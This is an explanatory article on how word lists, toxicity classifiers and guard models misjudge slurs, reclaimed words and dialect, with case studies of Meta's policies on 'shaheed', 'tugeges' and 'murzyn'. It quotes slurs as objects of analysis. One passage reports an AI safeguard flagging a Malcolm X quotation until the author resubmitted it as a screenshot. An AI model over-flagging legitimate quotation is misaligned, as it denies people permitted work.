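# Slurs, Reclaimed Words and Dialect: How Moderation Systems and Language Models Misjudge Words, and How to Correct Them

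## How a word can offend when its user means no harm

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and messages an online service shows, hides or removes. Software makes many of these decisions because no staff could read everything that users write. AI companies run similar software to check what people ask an assistant and what it answers. Much of this software relies on vocabulary. Slurs are words that demean people for belonging to a group, such as one defined by race, caste, sexuality or disability. They appear in abuse more often than in ordinary talk, so a system that reacts to them will catch some abuse. It will also mark some harmless text as harmful (over-flagging) and let some harmful text pass as harmless (missed harm). Much of the difficulty is that a word's effect depends on who says it, to whom and where.

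### Intent, convention and reception

In November 2020 the Uruguayan footballer Edinson Cavani, who had joined Manchester United the month before, scored twice in a match. A friend posted an affectionate message to him on Instagram, and Cavani replied publicly, "Gracias negrito". "Negrito" is a diminutive of the Spanish for "black". It was also the lifelong nickname of the friend, who was no darker than Cavani. The Football Association, which governs English football, charged Cavani with misconduct. Its *Reasons of the Regulatory Commission* (2020) show that the commission believed he wrote in affection, spoke no English and could not reasonably have known that anyone would take offence. The commission still described the words as "unquestionably offensive in this country", fined him £100,000 and suspended him for three matches, half the usual minimum.

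Cavani's intent was to thank a friend. Convention is what a word customarily conveys within a community of speakers, whoever uses it, and two communities were involved here. Uruguay's academy of letters described "negrito" as a common term of endearment between couples, friends, parents and children, according to the Irish sports site The42. A reader in Manchester who translates the word literally gets a racial label. Reception is how a particular hearer takes the word, and Cavani's 7.9 million followers could take it in different ways.

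In *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, the philosopher Renée Bolinger distinguishes between the offence a hearer takes, the offence an utterance warrants, and the offence it is rational for the hearer to take. An English reader who knew nothing of Uruguay or the nickname could rationally take offence at Cavani's reply, whether or not the reply warranted any. When someone uses a slur among friends who share the contempt, the word demeans its target without offending anyone present. Liu (2021) treats derogating as something the speaker does with the word, and offending as an effect on whoever hears it.

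Slurs offend regardless of the speaker's intentions, attitudes and beliefs, a property that Popa-Wyatt (2020) calls "offensive autonomy" in *Slurs, Pejoratives, and Hate Speech*. Philosophers still argue about why slurs have this power, and Jeshion (2026) disagrees with Stojnić and Lepore about it.

A moderation system has the text and perhaps the surrounding thread and a few facts about the account. From these it has to infer what the writer meant and how readers will take it. It usually relies on how a word is conventionally understood, often in the community that supplied the word list or the training examples.

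### Four sources of trouble

The simplest confusion arises when one spelling has several meanings, either because unrelated words share it (homonymy) or because one word has several related senses (polysemy). In Britain a "fag" is a cigarette, so a Londoner asking to borrow one types a word that is also a slur for gay men. The Spanish "zorra" means a vixen and, in slang, something close to "bitch" or "slut", so a filter that searches for the insult will also flag posts about foxes. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) recounts that women's rights groups objected when Spain entered a song called "Zorra" in the Eurovision contest.

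Slurs cause trouble even when their meaning is clear, because people repeat them for many reasons. Someone reporting what a stranger shouted at them on a bus may well include the slur in the complaint.

Reclaimed terms are slurs that members of the targeted group use without contempt, among themselves or to describe themselves. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) quotes two sentences from HateCheck, a public set of test cases for hate-speech detectors: "That's only natural for a queer like you", which is an attack, and "We fought hard for queer rights", which plainly is not. Researchers use the term contrast cases for such pairs of harmful and harmless texts, which share wording but use it to do different things.

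The last source of unintended offence is region, and "spaz" is the best-documented example. At the 2006 Masters, the golfer Tiger Woods said that he had putted like "a spaz". The remark drew almost no notice in the United States but caused controversy in other English-speaking countries, according to Sports Illustrated's *Word Games* (2006). The word comes from "spastic", a medical term for people with a form of paralysis. The lexicographer Ben Zimmer explained the regional difference in Language Log's *"Spastic" and a different kind of "word crime"* (2014). In America, the word had become playground slang for a clumsy person. In Britain, children in the early 1980s applied it to Joey Deacon, a man with cerebral palsy who appeared on the television programme *Blue Peter*. Respondents to a BBC survey later ranked "spastic" as the second most offensive term for disabled people.

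The singer Lizzo changed a lyric containing "spaz" in June 2022, and Beyoncé did the same weeks later. *Beyoncé Will Change a Lyric on Her Latest Album After Accusations* (Kilpatrick, 2022) reports that Beyoncé's publicist told NPR the word was "not used intentionally in a harmful way". The Independent's *Beyonce's lyrical controversy* adds that the word has its own sense in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans use. In AAE, it often describes the speaker as out of control or disorganised. So a song in one dialect reached listeners for whom the word was a slur against disabled people.

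However, national borders are only a rough guide to how a word will be received. In the comments on Zimmer's post, a reader who grew up in Texas in the 1950s and 1960s remembered the word as being as offensive as it is in Britain, while one from suburban London remembered it as harmless. Another reader distinguished "spastic", which is the same word in Britain and America but is received differently, from "fag", which has two unrelated meanings. A system can often tell which meaning of "fag" is intended from the rest of the sentence, such as a mention of smoking, but the sentence alone may not show whether "spastic" will offend.

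### How far ratings differ between countries

For *Taboo language across the globe* (2024), Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues collected enough ratings to show how common such differences are, which anecdotes about celebrities cannot do. They asked 1,046 people in 17 countries, speaking 13 languages, to write down every taboo word they could think of. Raters then saw the more frequent answers, mixed with ordinary words, in sets of six and picked the most and least offensive word in each set. Each word appeared in 30 sets, and the raters' choices gave it a score between 0 and 1.

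The study covered English-speaking populations in Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and the United States. Offensiveness scores for every pair of countries correlated above 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so a list from one country would be of some use in another. But the rankings of individual words differed. Americans ranked "retard" higher for offensiveness than Canadians or Australians did, but lower for tabooness. In Spanish, "maricón", a slur for gay men, ranked as more offensive in Spain than in Chile, while "puto", literally a male prostitute, ranked as more offensive in Chile.

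The scores are relative to the other words that the same sample rated, so readers cannot use them to judge whether one nation is less easily offended than another. The raters were volunteers aged 18 to 40 who had agreed to read harsh language, and Sulpizio and colleagues warn that the general public may find the words worse.

Raters scored a word's offensiveness by how offensive they personally found it, and its tabooness by how unacceptable they thought it was in most situations. Across the samples, the two ratings correlated at 0.71 on average, so people can tell the social rule about a word from their own reaction to it, and the two often differ.

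### Pride reclamation and insular reclamation

Jeshion's *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020) distinguishes two main ways that groups reclaim slurs. In pride reclamation, members of the group use the word with open pride and present it to the public as a fitting name for themselves. "Queer" is the standard example. At New York's 1990 Gay Pride Parade, activists handed out flyers urging readers to take up the word as a form of resistance. In insular reclamation, members use the word mainly to express camaraderie with others who face the same oppression, and they do not offer it to outsiders. The n-word is the standard example.

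Who may use a reclaimed slur depends on whether the group has adopted it as a public label or uses it only among its members. *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) explains the view that a group that adopts a word as its public label tacitly authorises outsiders to use it too, which is why a university can have a department of queer studies. Use within the group gives outsiders no such permission, because it expresses solidarity among people who share an experience of discrimination. The paper also discusses a rival account by the philosopher Claudia Bianchi, in which speakers who reclaim a slur echo bigots to mock them. A speaker's membership of the group is strong evidence of mockery. An outsider may feel the same scorn for bigots, but anyone who overhears the remark could take it at face value.

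An automated system is in much the same position as that eavesdropper. It can often judge a pride-reclaimed word from the sentence, since outsiders also use the word respectfully. Judging an insular one depends heavily on the speaker's identity, which may not be clear from the text.

In both kinds of reclamation, the old meaning usually survives beside the new one for a long time, and people still use "queer" as an insult. Members of a targeted group also disagree about such words. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had members of the targeted communities judge posts containing three slurs and found agreement between 0.06 and 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

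### How machines judge text

A word list is the oldest method and the easiest to understand. The program splits a message into words and flags the message if any of them is on the list. It doesn't take meaning into account, so its results depend on what the list contains. Sabadin and colleagues tested a list built from HurtLex, a collection of offensive words in more than fifty languages that its makers produced semi-automatically by translating from Italian. They first had to remove very common words, including the English "people". The list matched nothing in the Hindi test sentences, because they were written in Latin letters and the Hindi entries are in Devanagari.

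A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how abusive a text appears, usually between 0 and 1. Developers train it on thousands of examples that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable, adjusting its internal numbers until its scores come close to the labels. They don't specify which words matter, so the model learns whatever patterns accompany the label "abusive" in those examples. Modern classifiers do take neighbouring words into account, but they can learn a harmless use only if the examples include enough of it. According to Sabadin and colleagues, HateCheck found that four systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only about 18 to 40 per cent of harmless reclaimed slurs right. People often swear in friendly messages, so the training data include many harmless examples of swearing. The same process can lead a model to treat the plain name of a group as a sign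 of abuse if the name occurs mostly in abusive examples.

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or reply breaks a safety policy. It returns a verdict such as "unsafe", or a probability that the text is harmful. Some guard models learn the policy in training. Others receive it as written instructions with the message, so a platform can change a rule by editing a document. OpenAI advertised GPT-4 for this purpose, saying it could interpret the nuances of long policies and adapt immediately to updates. In informal tests that began in September 2023, Boicel found the company's safeguards much cruder. A quotation from a Malcolm X speech that contained the n-word drew a content warning, and Boicel got an explanation only after uploading the same words as a screenshot. Those systems are now old. The appeal of the method is still that a model can weigh a whole sentence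 against a rule, but how well it does so has to be measured.

### Two error rates and a threshold

Both the classifier and many guard models produce a number, and someone must choose the threshold, the point at which the system acts. Suppose a platform tests a classifier on 1,000 texts, of which people have judged 900 harmless and 100 harmful. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Harmless texts flagged (of 900) | False-positive rate | Harmful texts missed (of 100) | Miss rate |
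|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 270 | 30% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10% | 25 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 27 | 3% | 50 | 50% |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts the system flags. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful texts it lets through. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and raises the miss rate. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often each error occurs. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier gets 885 of the 1,000 texts right, but 90 of the 165 texts it flags are harmless.

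Real systems do worse on hard cases. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems on harmless sentences written to resemble hate speech, and on hateful sentences that contain no slurs or profanity. In English, the word list flagged 52.7 per cent of the harmless sentences and missed 60.7 per cent of the hateful ones. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model released in 2025, flagged 26.2 per cent of the harmless sentences and missed 8.6 per cent of the hateful ones.

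### Why both errors can fall on the same community

A moderation system that relies on familiar wording can wrongly flag a community's everyday speech and also miss abuse aimed at that community. Members may use reclaimed terms, or dialect that resembles what the system has learned to classify as abuse. The abuse aimed at them may use a language, spelling or code word that the system has rarely encountered. For example, some Americans have used "Monday" as a coded slur for Black people, but no sensible word list would include it. The labels used to train a system can contribute to both errors: Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which annotators (the people who label examples) with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

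There is still little direct evidence that over-flagging and missed harm overlap, and Sabadin and colleagues call the general claim an inference. Most studies of over-flagging concern varieties of English, while most studies of missed harm concern languages with little training data. The one clear case in their own test was the performance on Arabic of PolyGuard, a guard model trained on seventeen languages including Arabic. It flagged 69.0 per cent of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 15.9 per cent of the hateful ones, nearly three times its rate in any other language except romanised Hindi. Native speakers could tell the Arabic sentences apart well enough, so they were not hopelessly ambiguous. However, PolyGuard was only one of five systems tested, the sentences were artificial, and the task was not the one it was built for. All three researchers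 also have ties to a company that develops rival detection methods.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem for a community in that position. If the platform raises it to reduce false alarms for Arabic speakers, more hate in Arabic gets through, and if the platform lowers it to catch that hate, it silences more people whose speech was harmless.

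## Choosing whether the rule bans the word, the use or the effect

Before setting a threshold, a platform must decide which texts count as harmful, and it can base that decision on the word, the use or the effect. A word rule prohibits certain words wherever they appear. A use rule prohibits those words only when they are used to insult people or express contempt for them. An effect rule prohibits messages that harm a person, such as by demeaning or threatening them, whatever words they use. Cavani's "Gracias negrito" would break a word rule that listed "negrito" but not a use rule, since he was thanking a friend. Under an effect rule, the outcome would depend on whether the platform considered the effect on the friend or on an offended reader in Manchester.

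### Banning the word

A rule that bans a word is the easiest kind to learn and apply. Users can find out in advance which words are banned, moderators in different countries will usually reach the same decision, and a simple program can check millions of posts. Abusers also gain nothing by claiming that an insult was a joke or a quotation.

Banning the word itself also has some support from philosophy. In 2013, Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued for prohibitionism, the view that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, so saying one breaks a taboo whatever the speaker meant. Their best evidence is quotation. Quoting a word normally cuts it off from its meaning, so a sentence noting that "Italian" has seven letters doesn't describe anyone as Italian. Slurs, however, seem to offend even when quoted. Lepore (2024) recounts in *Inflammatory Language* that when the New York Times published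 an essay in 2021 that spelled out the n-word in order to discuss it, the editors added a warning and explained their decision separately. Prohibitionism easily accounts for this because the taboo also covers the word inside quotation marks. Someone who says a slur in ignorance also breaks the taboo, although ignorance may excuse them. Reclaimed use is harder to explain, and prohibitionists have to treat members of the targeted group as exempt.

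Lepore no longer holds this view. He points out that people have forbidden many words that did not become slurs, including the Hebrew name of God and, in the nineteenth-century Russian Empire, the words of whole languages. He also thinks prohibitionism reverses cause and effect, since people forbid slurs because they are offensive.

His more serious objection is that harmless words can offend because they resemble slurs. In *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, Stojnić and Lepore (2025) describe an instructor who told a class that Mandarin speakers often fill pauses with their word for "that", and then said the word. It sounds like the n-word, and the lesson caused outrage despite this explanation. In Australia, Krispy Kreme withdrew an advertisement and apologised after replacing the o's in "congratulations" with doughnuts, which left part of the word looking like a racial slur. Stojnić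 and Lepore conclude that the offence comes from a slur's usual sound or spelling, whichever word the speaker is using. Lepore finds further evidence in written Chinese, where one name for the Yao people has two forms that sound identical, but only the form containing the component for "beast" is offensive.

This theory fits keyword filters well, since they too respond to spelling rather than meaning. It also suggests that some evasion does limited harm, because a slur can lose its force when asterisks replace some of its letters. But it gives a platform no reason to delete everything that offends. A filter that detected offense perfectly would still delete the Mandarin lesson. Stojnić and Lepore treat whether an utterance offends and whether the speaker did wrong as separate questions, and they firmly reject blanket censorship.

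Other philosophers still think the word itself matters. In *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, Antony (2025) replies that a sound offends because hearers recognise a particular word in it. She argues that this better explains mispronounced slurs, speakers who pick up a slur naively, and words that become slurs or stop being slurs over time. A rule that bans the word treats quotation, reclaimed use and innocent ignorance the same as abuse, whichever side is right about why slurs offend.

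### Judging the use

Most philosophers have looked for the offence of slurs in their meaning. A use rule fits that approach, because if contempt is part of the meaning, someone who isn't expressing the meaning isn't expressing contempt. Quotation should then be harmless, but people don't react to it that way. Stojnić and Lepore add another test, using "mudblood", the slur for wizards with non-magical parents in the Harry Potter novels, as a stand-in for real slurs. They note that a speaker can say "I love mudbloods! They are my favorite wizards!" without self-contradiction, though the remark is still offensive. If contempt were part of the slur's meaning, they argue, denying it should sound as confused as saying that John stopped smoking and never smoked.

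Reclamation is the main argument for a use rule, and theories of meaning explain it better. In Bianchi's echoic account, speakers reclaim a slur by repeating it to mock the bigots who use it. The slur keeps its derogatory meaning, and only the evident mockery makes it harmless. An outsider who copies a friend's greeting without understanding the slur in it conveys no mockery, so the account does little to excuse innocent ignorance. It also has trouble explaining reclaimed words that have become routine, because a phrase like "queer studies" mocks nobody.

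Jeshion's polysemy account handles that case more naturally. On this view, reclamation gives the word a second established meaning alongside the old one, just as the Spanish word "zorra" can mean a female fox or be used as an insult. An outsider who has learned only the friendly meaning would be using the word in that sense, though hearers who know the old one may misunderstand. The usual objection is that speakers can normally use any meaning a word has, but outsiders cannot adopt the friendly sense of the n-word. Jeshion's category of insular reclamation partly answers this objection, because the custom that creates the new meaning also restricts who may use it.

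Jusińska argues that the two accounts complement each other because a new meaning starts through repeated echoing. If so, a rule-writer needs both, since judging the same word may depend on the speaker's identity at first and become easier to do from the sentence later.

A use rule is hard to apply because someone must work out what the writer was doing, often from a single post. This takes more work than matching words against a list, and moderators will disagree. The rule also gives abusers a reason to disguise insults as quotations or claim to belong to the targeted group. A platform can reduce these problems by requiring clear signs of a harmless purpose, but people writing casually to friends rarely supply them.

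### Judging the effect

An effect rule can reach harm that the other two miss, because it doesn't require a listed word. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult who sends this to a 13-year-old may be grooming the child, while an older sister who sends it may be planning a surprise present. They argue that acts such as demanding secrecy or isolating someone occur in every language, though the vocabulary for them varies, so a system that recognised the acts should work more evenly across languages. They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it, because nobody has yet built the necessary test sets. The main difficulty is that the wording is identical in both cases, so a system needs to know who sent the message and what came before it.

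Effect rules have a philosophical basis in the study of speech acts, the things people do by speaking. *Call me by my name* (Bianchi, 2024) focuses on what speakers do with slurs rather than what slurs mean, and describes how derogatory uses help create harmful identities for targets, speakers and others who hear them. On this approach, a woman reporting a slur that a stranger shouted at her demeans nobody, and neither do friends exchanging a reclaimed term. Innocent ignorance is harder to judge, because a remark may demean a listener without the speaker knowing.

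A platform that adopts an effect rule therefore has to say which effect it means. If the test is whether readers take offence, the rule will catch the Krispy Kreme advertisement, and the most easily offended reader will determine what everyone else can post. It will also miss a slur exchanged among bigots who all enjoy it. A rule against demeaning or threatening people avoids both problems, but users will find it harder to predict than a list of forbidden words.

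### How "shaheed" became Meta's most removed word

For years, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, applied something close to a word rule to "shaheed" (شهيد), an Arabic honorific that English speakers usually translate as "martyr". Many other languages have borrowed the word. According to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024), people use it for someone who dies for their country or while performing a religious duty, and for victims of violence or natural disaster. It is also a first name and, in some regions, a surname. The New Zealand government used the plural, "shuhada", for the people murdered in the Christchurch mosque shootings.

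Meta keeps an unpublished list of people and organisations it designates as dangerous. The list includes everyone on certain United States government lists, which cover drug traffickers as well as terrorists. Meta prohibited praise of anyone in the list's most serious tier. It treated "shaheed" as praise whenever the word was applied to a designated person, because it took the word to mean "martyr" and considered "martyr" a compliment. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* (2024) explains that the company did not remove the word on its own or when it referred to other people. But moderators had to remove any post that applied it to a designated person, and Meta's usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply. Each removal also counted as a severe strike, which could quickly get an account suspended.

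The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, gave examples of posts the rule would remove. Meta would take down a resident's complaint about potholes if the road's name included the honorific and the name of a designated person. It would also take down a government's announcement of such a person's death, or a human rights worker's account of his summary execution. The rule also made mistakes more likely about people who were not on the list. A family mourning a relative killed in a terrorist attack might call him "shaheed" and name the attackers, and a moderator or classifier could easily apply the honorific to one of the attackers instead.

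Meta told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms, but gave no public count. In its press release, *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities*, the Board called it the company's "most censored word". Meta conceded that it might be removing a significant amount of speech that did not praise anyone, particularly by Arabic speakers. An internal review that began in 2020 had ended without agreement, and in February 2023 the company asked the Board for advice. Such advice does not bind Meta, unlike the Board's rulings on individual posts.

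### The argument over loosening the rule

Supporters of the ban had a serious concern, because terrorist organisations use "shaheed" to honour people who die committing violence, and that honour can help attract recruits. Some groups told the Board that tolerating the word would gradually make terrorism seem normal and endanger Jewish people in particular. When the Board published its opinion in March 2024, CyberWell, a group that campaigns against antisemitism online, described it in *Shaheed* as loosening Meta's policy on the glorification of violence. The Board accepted that some killers had been drawn to martyrdom, but found no research showing that using the word on social media caused violence.

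The Board was finishing its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and it delayed publication to study how people used the word during the war that followed. Researchers reviewed more than 12,000 public posts and found only two that supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence about the ban, because the sample excluded any praise of Hamas that Meta had already deleted. Meta, which could see what it had removed, told the Board that the crisis had not changed how people used or understood the word.

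The Board's majority concluded that the ban was disproportionate. A minority disagreed. Some of them thought terrorists' use of the word was dangerous enough to justify keeping the ban, even though it restricted free expression. Others noted that nobody had good data on the harm the word caused or on how often Meta removed it wrongly, and preferred to err on the side of safety.

The Integrity Institute's *Comment on Meta's Approach to the Term "Shaheed"* recommended that Meta stop using the word as a signal altogether. It argued that an automated system trained on any version of the rule would learn to react to the word, or to common names that also appear on the list, and that moderators unsure whom a name referred to would also over-enforce.

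### Replacing a word with signals of violence

Meta had offered the Board a choice between keeping the ban and relaxing it in one of two ways. The first would have required moderators to confirm that a post fell within an exception, such as news reporting, before allowing it. Meta expected this to need much more human review and produce many more errors. The second would have allowed the word unless the post contained further praise or one of six signals of violence. Meta had taken these signals from its rules on incitement, which deal partly with short-lived dangers such as those at polling stations and protests. The Board preferred the second option but shortened the list of signals.

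| Signal that Meta proposed | What the Board recommended |
|---|---|
| Picture of a weapon | Keep |
| Statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so | Keep |
| Military language | Drop as too broad |
| Reference to arson, looting or other destruction of property | Drop as too broad |
| Reference to known real-world violence | Limit to attacks and other events that Meta has designated |
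| Threats, or support for violence against people | Drop, because another rule already prohibits them |

Under the Board's version, a post that calls a designated person "shaheed" stays up unless it contains one of the three remaining signals or breaks another rule. Even a post with a signal can stay up if it clearly reports on, neutrally discusses or condemns the person. The Board insisted on this exception because news outlets often illustrate reports of a militant's death with a photograph of him holding a gun.

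This is a use rule that has some of the advantages of a word rule. Moderators still have to decide whether the writer is honouring violence, but they look for signals they can point to in the post. These signals are imperfect. A eulogy for a bomber that shows no weapon and mentions no attack could pass unless it breaks the separate rule on glorification, and a news report can contain all three signals without honouring violence.

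Meta's earlier research had found that the discarded signals often accompanied violent speech, and the company worried that moderators could not reliably tell a neutral post with a weapon from an admiring one. It therefore tested the revised guidance on a sample of real posts from the countries where the word was most common. In July 2024 it reported that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately, and it agreed to adopt the recommendation in full. It did not publish error rates for the test.

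Each word needs its own assessment in each language. The Board also warned Meta against automatically applying its conclusions about "shaheed" to "martyr", which has a narrower range of meanings in English. It criticised Meta for once using the same example in its public rules in English and Arabic, simply translating "martyr" as "shaheed".

### What the 19.5 per cent rise measures

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) contains the only published measure of the change. Its data team searched Meta's research archive for posts containing "shaheed" that had received more than 50,000 views, and found 31,498 across two periods. There were 19.5 per cent more per day between October 2024 and April 2025, after the new rule took effect, than between March and August 2024. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) cites this increase as evidence of the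 policy's impact.

The figure counts posts, not moderation errors. We would expect it to rise if Meta had stopped deleting harmless posts, but an increase in harmful posts would also have raised it, because it does not separate mourners and journalists from people praising killers. It also leaves out posts with smaller audiences, which include most of what ordinary people write. The news changed between the two periods as well. Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in late September 2024 and sent troops into Lebanon days later, which would have led many people to use the word under any rule.

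To find out whether the new rule worked better, someone would have to sample removed and surviving posts from before and after the change and ask people who know the language to judge them. That would give a false-positive rate and a miss rate for each version of the rule. Meta has the removed posts, but it told the Board that it did not expect to publish accuracy figures by language or region.

### The wording of current rules

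Most written policies mix the three approaches. Meta's ban on slurs, part of its hateful conduct policy, uses lists of prohibited words for different countries. The same policy has exceptions for purposes such as satire and raising awareness, and users who appeal against a removal can now explain the context. A post can therefore be removed because it contains a listed word and then restored because of the writer's purpose.

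Meta's policy on dangerous people requires writers to do more to make their purpose clear. Since December 2023 it has prohibited "glorification", which covers defending a designated person's violence or celebrating it as an achievement. It also prohibits "unclear or contextless references", so Meta would remove an uncaptioned photograph of a designated person because the user has not made the purpose clear. The exceptions protect people who explain themselves, which someone posting for friends who already know the context may not think to do.

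Guard models receive much shorter rules. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares the hate categories of four moderation systems. Meta's Llama Guard 3 prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". This is an effect rule, and Chance and Chang argue that it would allow reclaimed slurs if applied faithfully. The hate category in OpenAI's moderation system covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" on grounds such as race, disability or caste. This wording puts more weight on what the writer is doing.

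Google's ShieldGemma comes closer to a word rule. Its policy explicitly mentions racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. A Black user greeting a friend with the n-word could fall under either part, and the policy has no rule for which one prevails. ShieldGemma receives its policy with each message, so an operator can at least rewrite it. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, has a category called "Toxic Language & Hate Speech" but no definition of it. Its output shows only whether a request or reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal, so a platform that uses it cannot tell whether a flagged message fell into that category.

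## Keeping a word list for each language and country

Moderation often starts from a word list, even when the rule depends on how people use a word, because the list determines which posts anyone examines. Whoever keeps the list has to decide which words belong on it, where each entry applies and when to remove it. Meta has published an account of how it makes these decisions, and two Oversight Board rulings show how the process went wrong in Kenya and Poland.

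### How a word gets onto Meta's lists

According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, regional staff first study what a word means in their area and how common it is on the company's platforms, and they may draw on news articles and academic studies. They must also collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content that contain the word. Policy staff then compare this evidence with Meta's definition of a slur. In a reply to the Board about a 2022 case, Meta added that its public policy and communications teams also review each new entry, with government regulation and local culture in mind.

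Meta does not explain how staff choose the 50 examples or how many must be abusive. If staff chose 50 posts at random and 40 were abusive, the true share could plausibly be from about 67 to 89 per cent. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would not help if the posts came from an unrepresentative source. Posts from an election campaign will mostly show how campaigners use the word, and posts that users have reported will include a higher share of abuse than posts in general.

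Each entry belongs to a "market", which Meta defines as a combination of countries and languages or dialects. The Southern Cone market, for example, covers Spanish posts from Argentina, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay. A French post from Argentina goes to reviewers for a French-speaking market, because language usually matters more than location. A Spanish comment written in Manchester, like Cavani's, would presumably reach a reviewer who reads Spanish, but not necessarily a Uruguayan.

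A word on one market's list can also affect moderation in other markets. When a post in one language contains a slur from another market's list, Meta's software highlights the word for reviewers in every market. The Oversight Board found Meta's explanation confusing because the company had described its ban on slurs as global but had also said it prohibited a listed word in the market whose list included it.

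Moderators can leave a listed word up if the writer uses it positively, in another sense or about themselves, or is reporting, discussing or condemning it. If the context is missing and no exception applies, Meta leans towards removal, so in effect the writer has to show that the post is harmless. Moderators also work from instructions in English. Meta refused the Board's request to translate them into Arabic, arguing that the guidance changes often and translations would lag behind.

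Meta audits its lists every year to check whether each word is still offensive, and runs extra audits around elections and crises. Regional staff can propose additions or removals at any time.

### "Tugeges" and a meaning that had moved on

"Tugeges" comes from a Kikuyu verb meaning to stare in puzzlement. A "kagege" is someone so confused that they gape at the world. The plural is "tugege", and "tugeges" adds an English ending. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* explains that during the 2022 general election, Kenyans widely used the word for Kikuyu voters who they thought had not considered the consequences of their vote. In January 2024, Meta added it to the slur list for its Swahili markets, defining it as "retarded Kikuyu".

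Experts told the Board that in recent years the word had also come to mean anyone, of any ethnicity, who votes out of blind loyalty. Other Kenyan languages have similar words. In September 2023, four months before Meta listed the word, Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a state agency, said it had no plans to ban the word as hate speech. In June 2024 the agency warned people not to use it against political opponents, calling it hurtful and dehumanising, but did not include it in its lexicon of hate speech.

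In February 2025, Kenya's former deputy president Rigathi Gachagua, a Kikuyu, was supporting Raila Odinga, a Luo, for chairperson of the African Union. A Facebook user commented that Gachagua's statement was meant for "tugeges", referring to his supporters. Meta's software removed the comment, and the company recorded a strike against the account. The user appealed, but a moderator upheld the removal. Meta had announced the previous month that it would rely less on automation to enforce its hateful conduct policy. It kept automatic removal in Kenya because campaigning for the 2027 election had already begun and the country has a history of ethnic violence around elections, including post-election violence in 2008 that killed 1,200 people.

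The Board asked Meta about the word in June 2025. Meta reviewed it again, found that people were also using it to criticise politicians for their political role, and took it off the list in July. Meta restored the comment on 23 July, five months after the user posted it.

The Legal Journal on Technology's *Public Comment* (2025) called Meta's definition an extreme misinterpretation. The Board accepted that the word could be an ethnic insult and that its use in 2022 could have met Meta's definition of a slur, but concluded that it should not have been on the list in February 2025, and arguably not in January 2024 either. Meta had recorded one meaning of the word during one election and kept enforcing it after usage had changed.

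An annual audit should have covered "tugeges" during the eighteen months it was listed. But Meta told the Board that how often it audited its lists depended on its resources, including regional expertise. Meta began its 2025 audit of the Swahili lists only after the Board's questions had led it to remove the word.

### "Murzyn" and a word that Meta left off

The Polish word "murzyn" means a Black person, and Poles disagree about whether it is a slur. Notes from Poland reports that for decades most people did not consider it offensive. The word derives from "Moor" rather than from a word for a colour, so many Poles took it to describe an ethnic or cultural group and thought "czarny" ("black") was the racist term. Some prominent linguists agreed. The commentator who describes this argument rejects it, arguing that treating all Black people as a single culture is itself a colonial idea.

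The linguist Marek Łaziński reached a similar conclusion in an opinion for the Polish Language Council, which advises on usage. According to wMeritum, he wrote that "Murzyn" had once been neutral but now undoubtedly carried negative connotations. By then it rarely appeared in the press, and then usually in articles about the dispute over it. Sayings such as "a hundred years behind the Murzyns", meaning backward, reinforce those connotations. The dispute reached a wider public in 2020, when a young woman of mixed race held a sign reading "Stop Calling Me Murzyn" at a demonstration in Warsaw. Linde-Usiekniewicz and Michalak, in *You as value in the debate concerning the lexeme Murzyn*, analyse Facebook posts from the debate and treat the word as the Polish counterpart of the n-word.

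Meta considered listing "murzyn" in 2023 but decided against it. It reasoned that the word had historically been neutral, although people could use it with contempt, and that its similarity to other words could lead to wrongful removals. That risk is real, since "murzynek" is the name of a popular chocolate cake and Murzyn is a surname.

Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, the far-right Confederation alliance posted a meme showing a Black man walking up behind the prime minister, Donald Tusk. In the text, the alliance asked whether the reader had voted for Tusk's party and announced the arrival of "the murzyn from the immigration pact". The post received about 170,000 views, and Meta left it up although ten users reported it.

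In the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a majority ruled that the meme contained a slur and had to be removed. It relied on the sayings, revised dictionary definitions and evidence that the word had once meant "a slave". It gave particular weight to the view of Black people in Poland that the word was derogatory and harmful. A minority replied that, under Meta's definition, a slur must inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation, and that evidence of offence and a historical association with oppression did not prove that the word did so. The Board recommended adding "murzyn" to the Polish list.

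In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it had decided to treat the word as a "proxy term" instead, meaning a word that people often use to stand for a protected group. An attack on "murzyns" therefore counts as an attack on Black people, but using the word alone does not break the rules. Meta recorded the recommendation as partly implemented and closed the matter.

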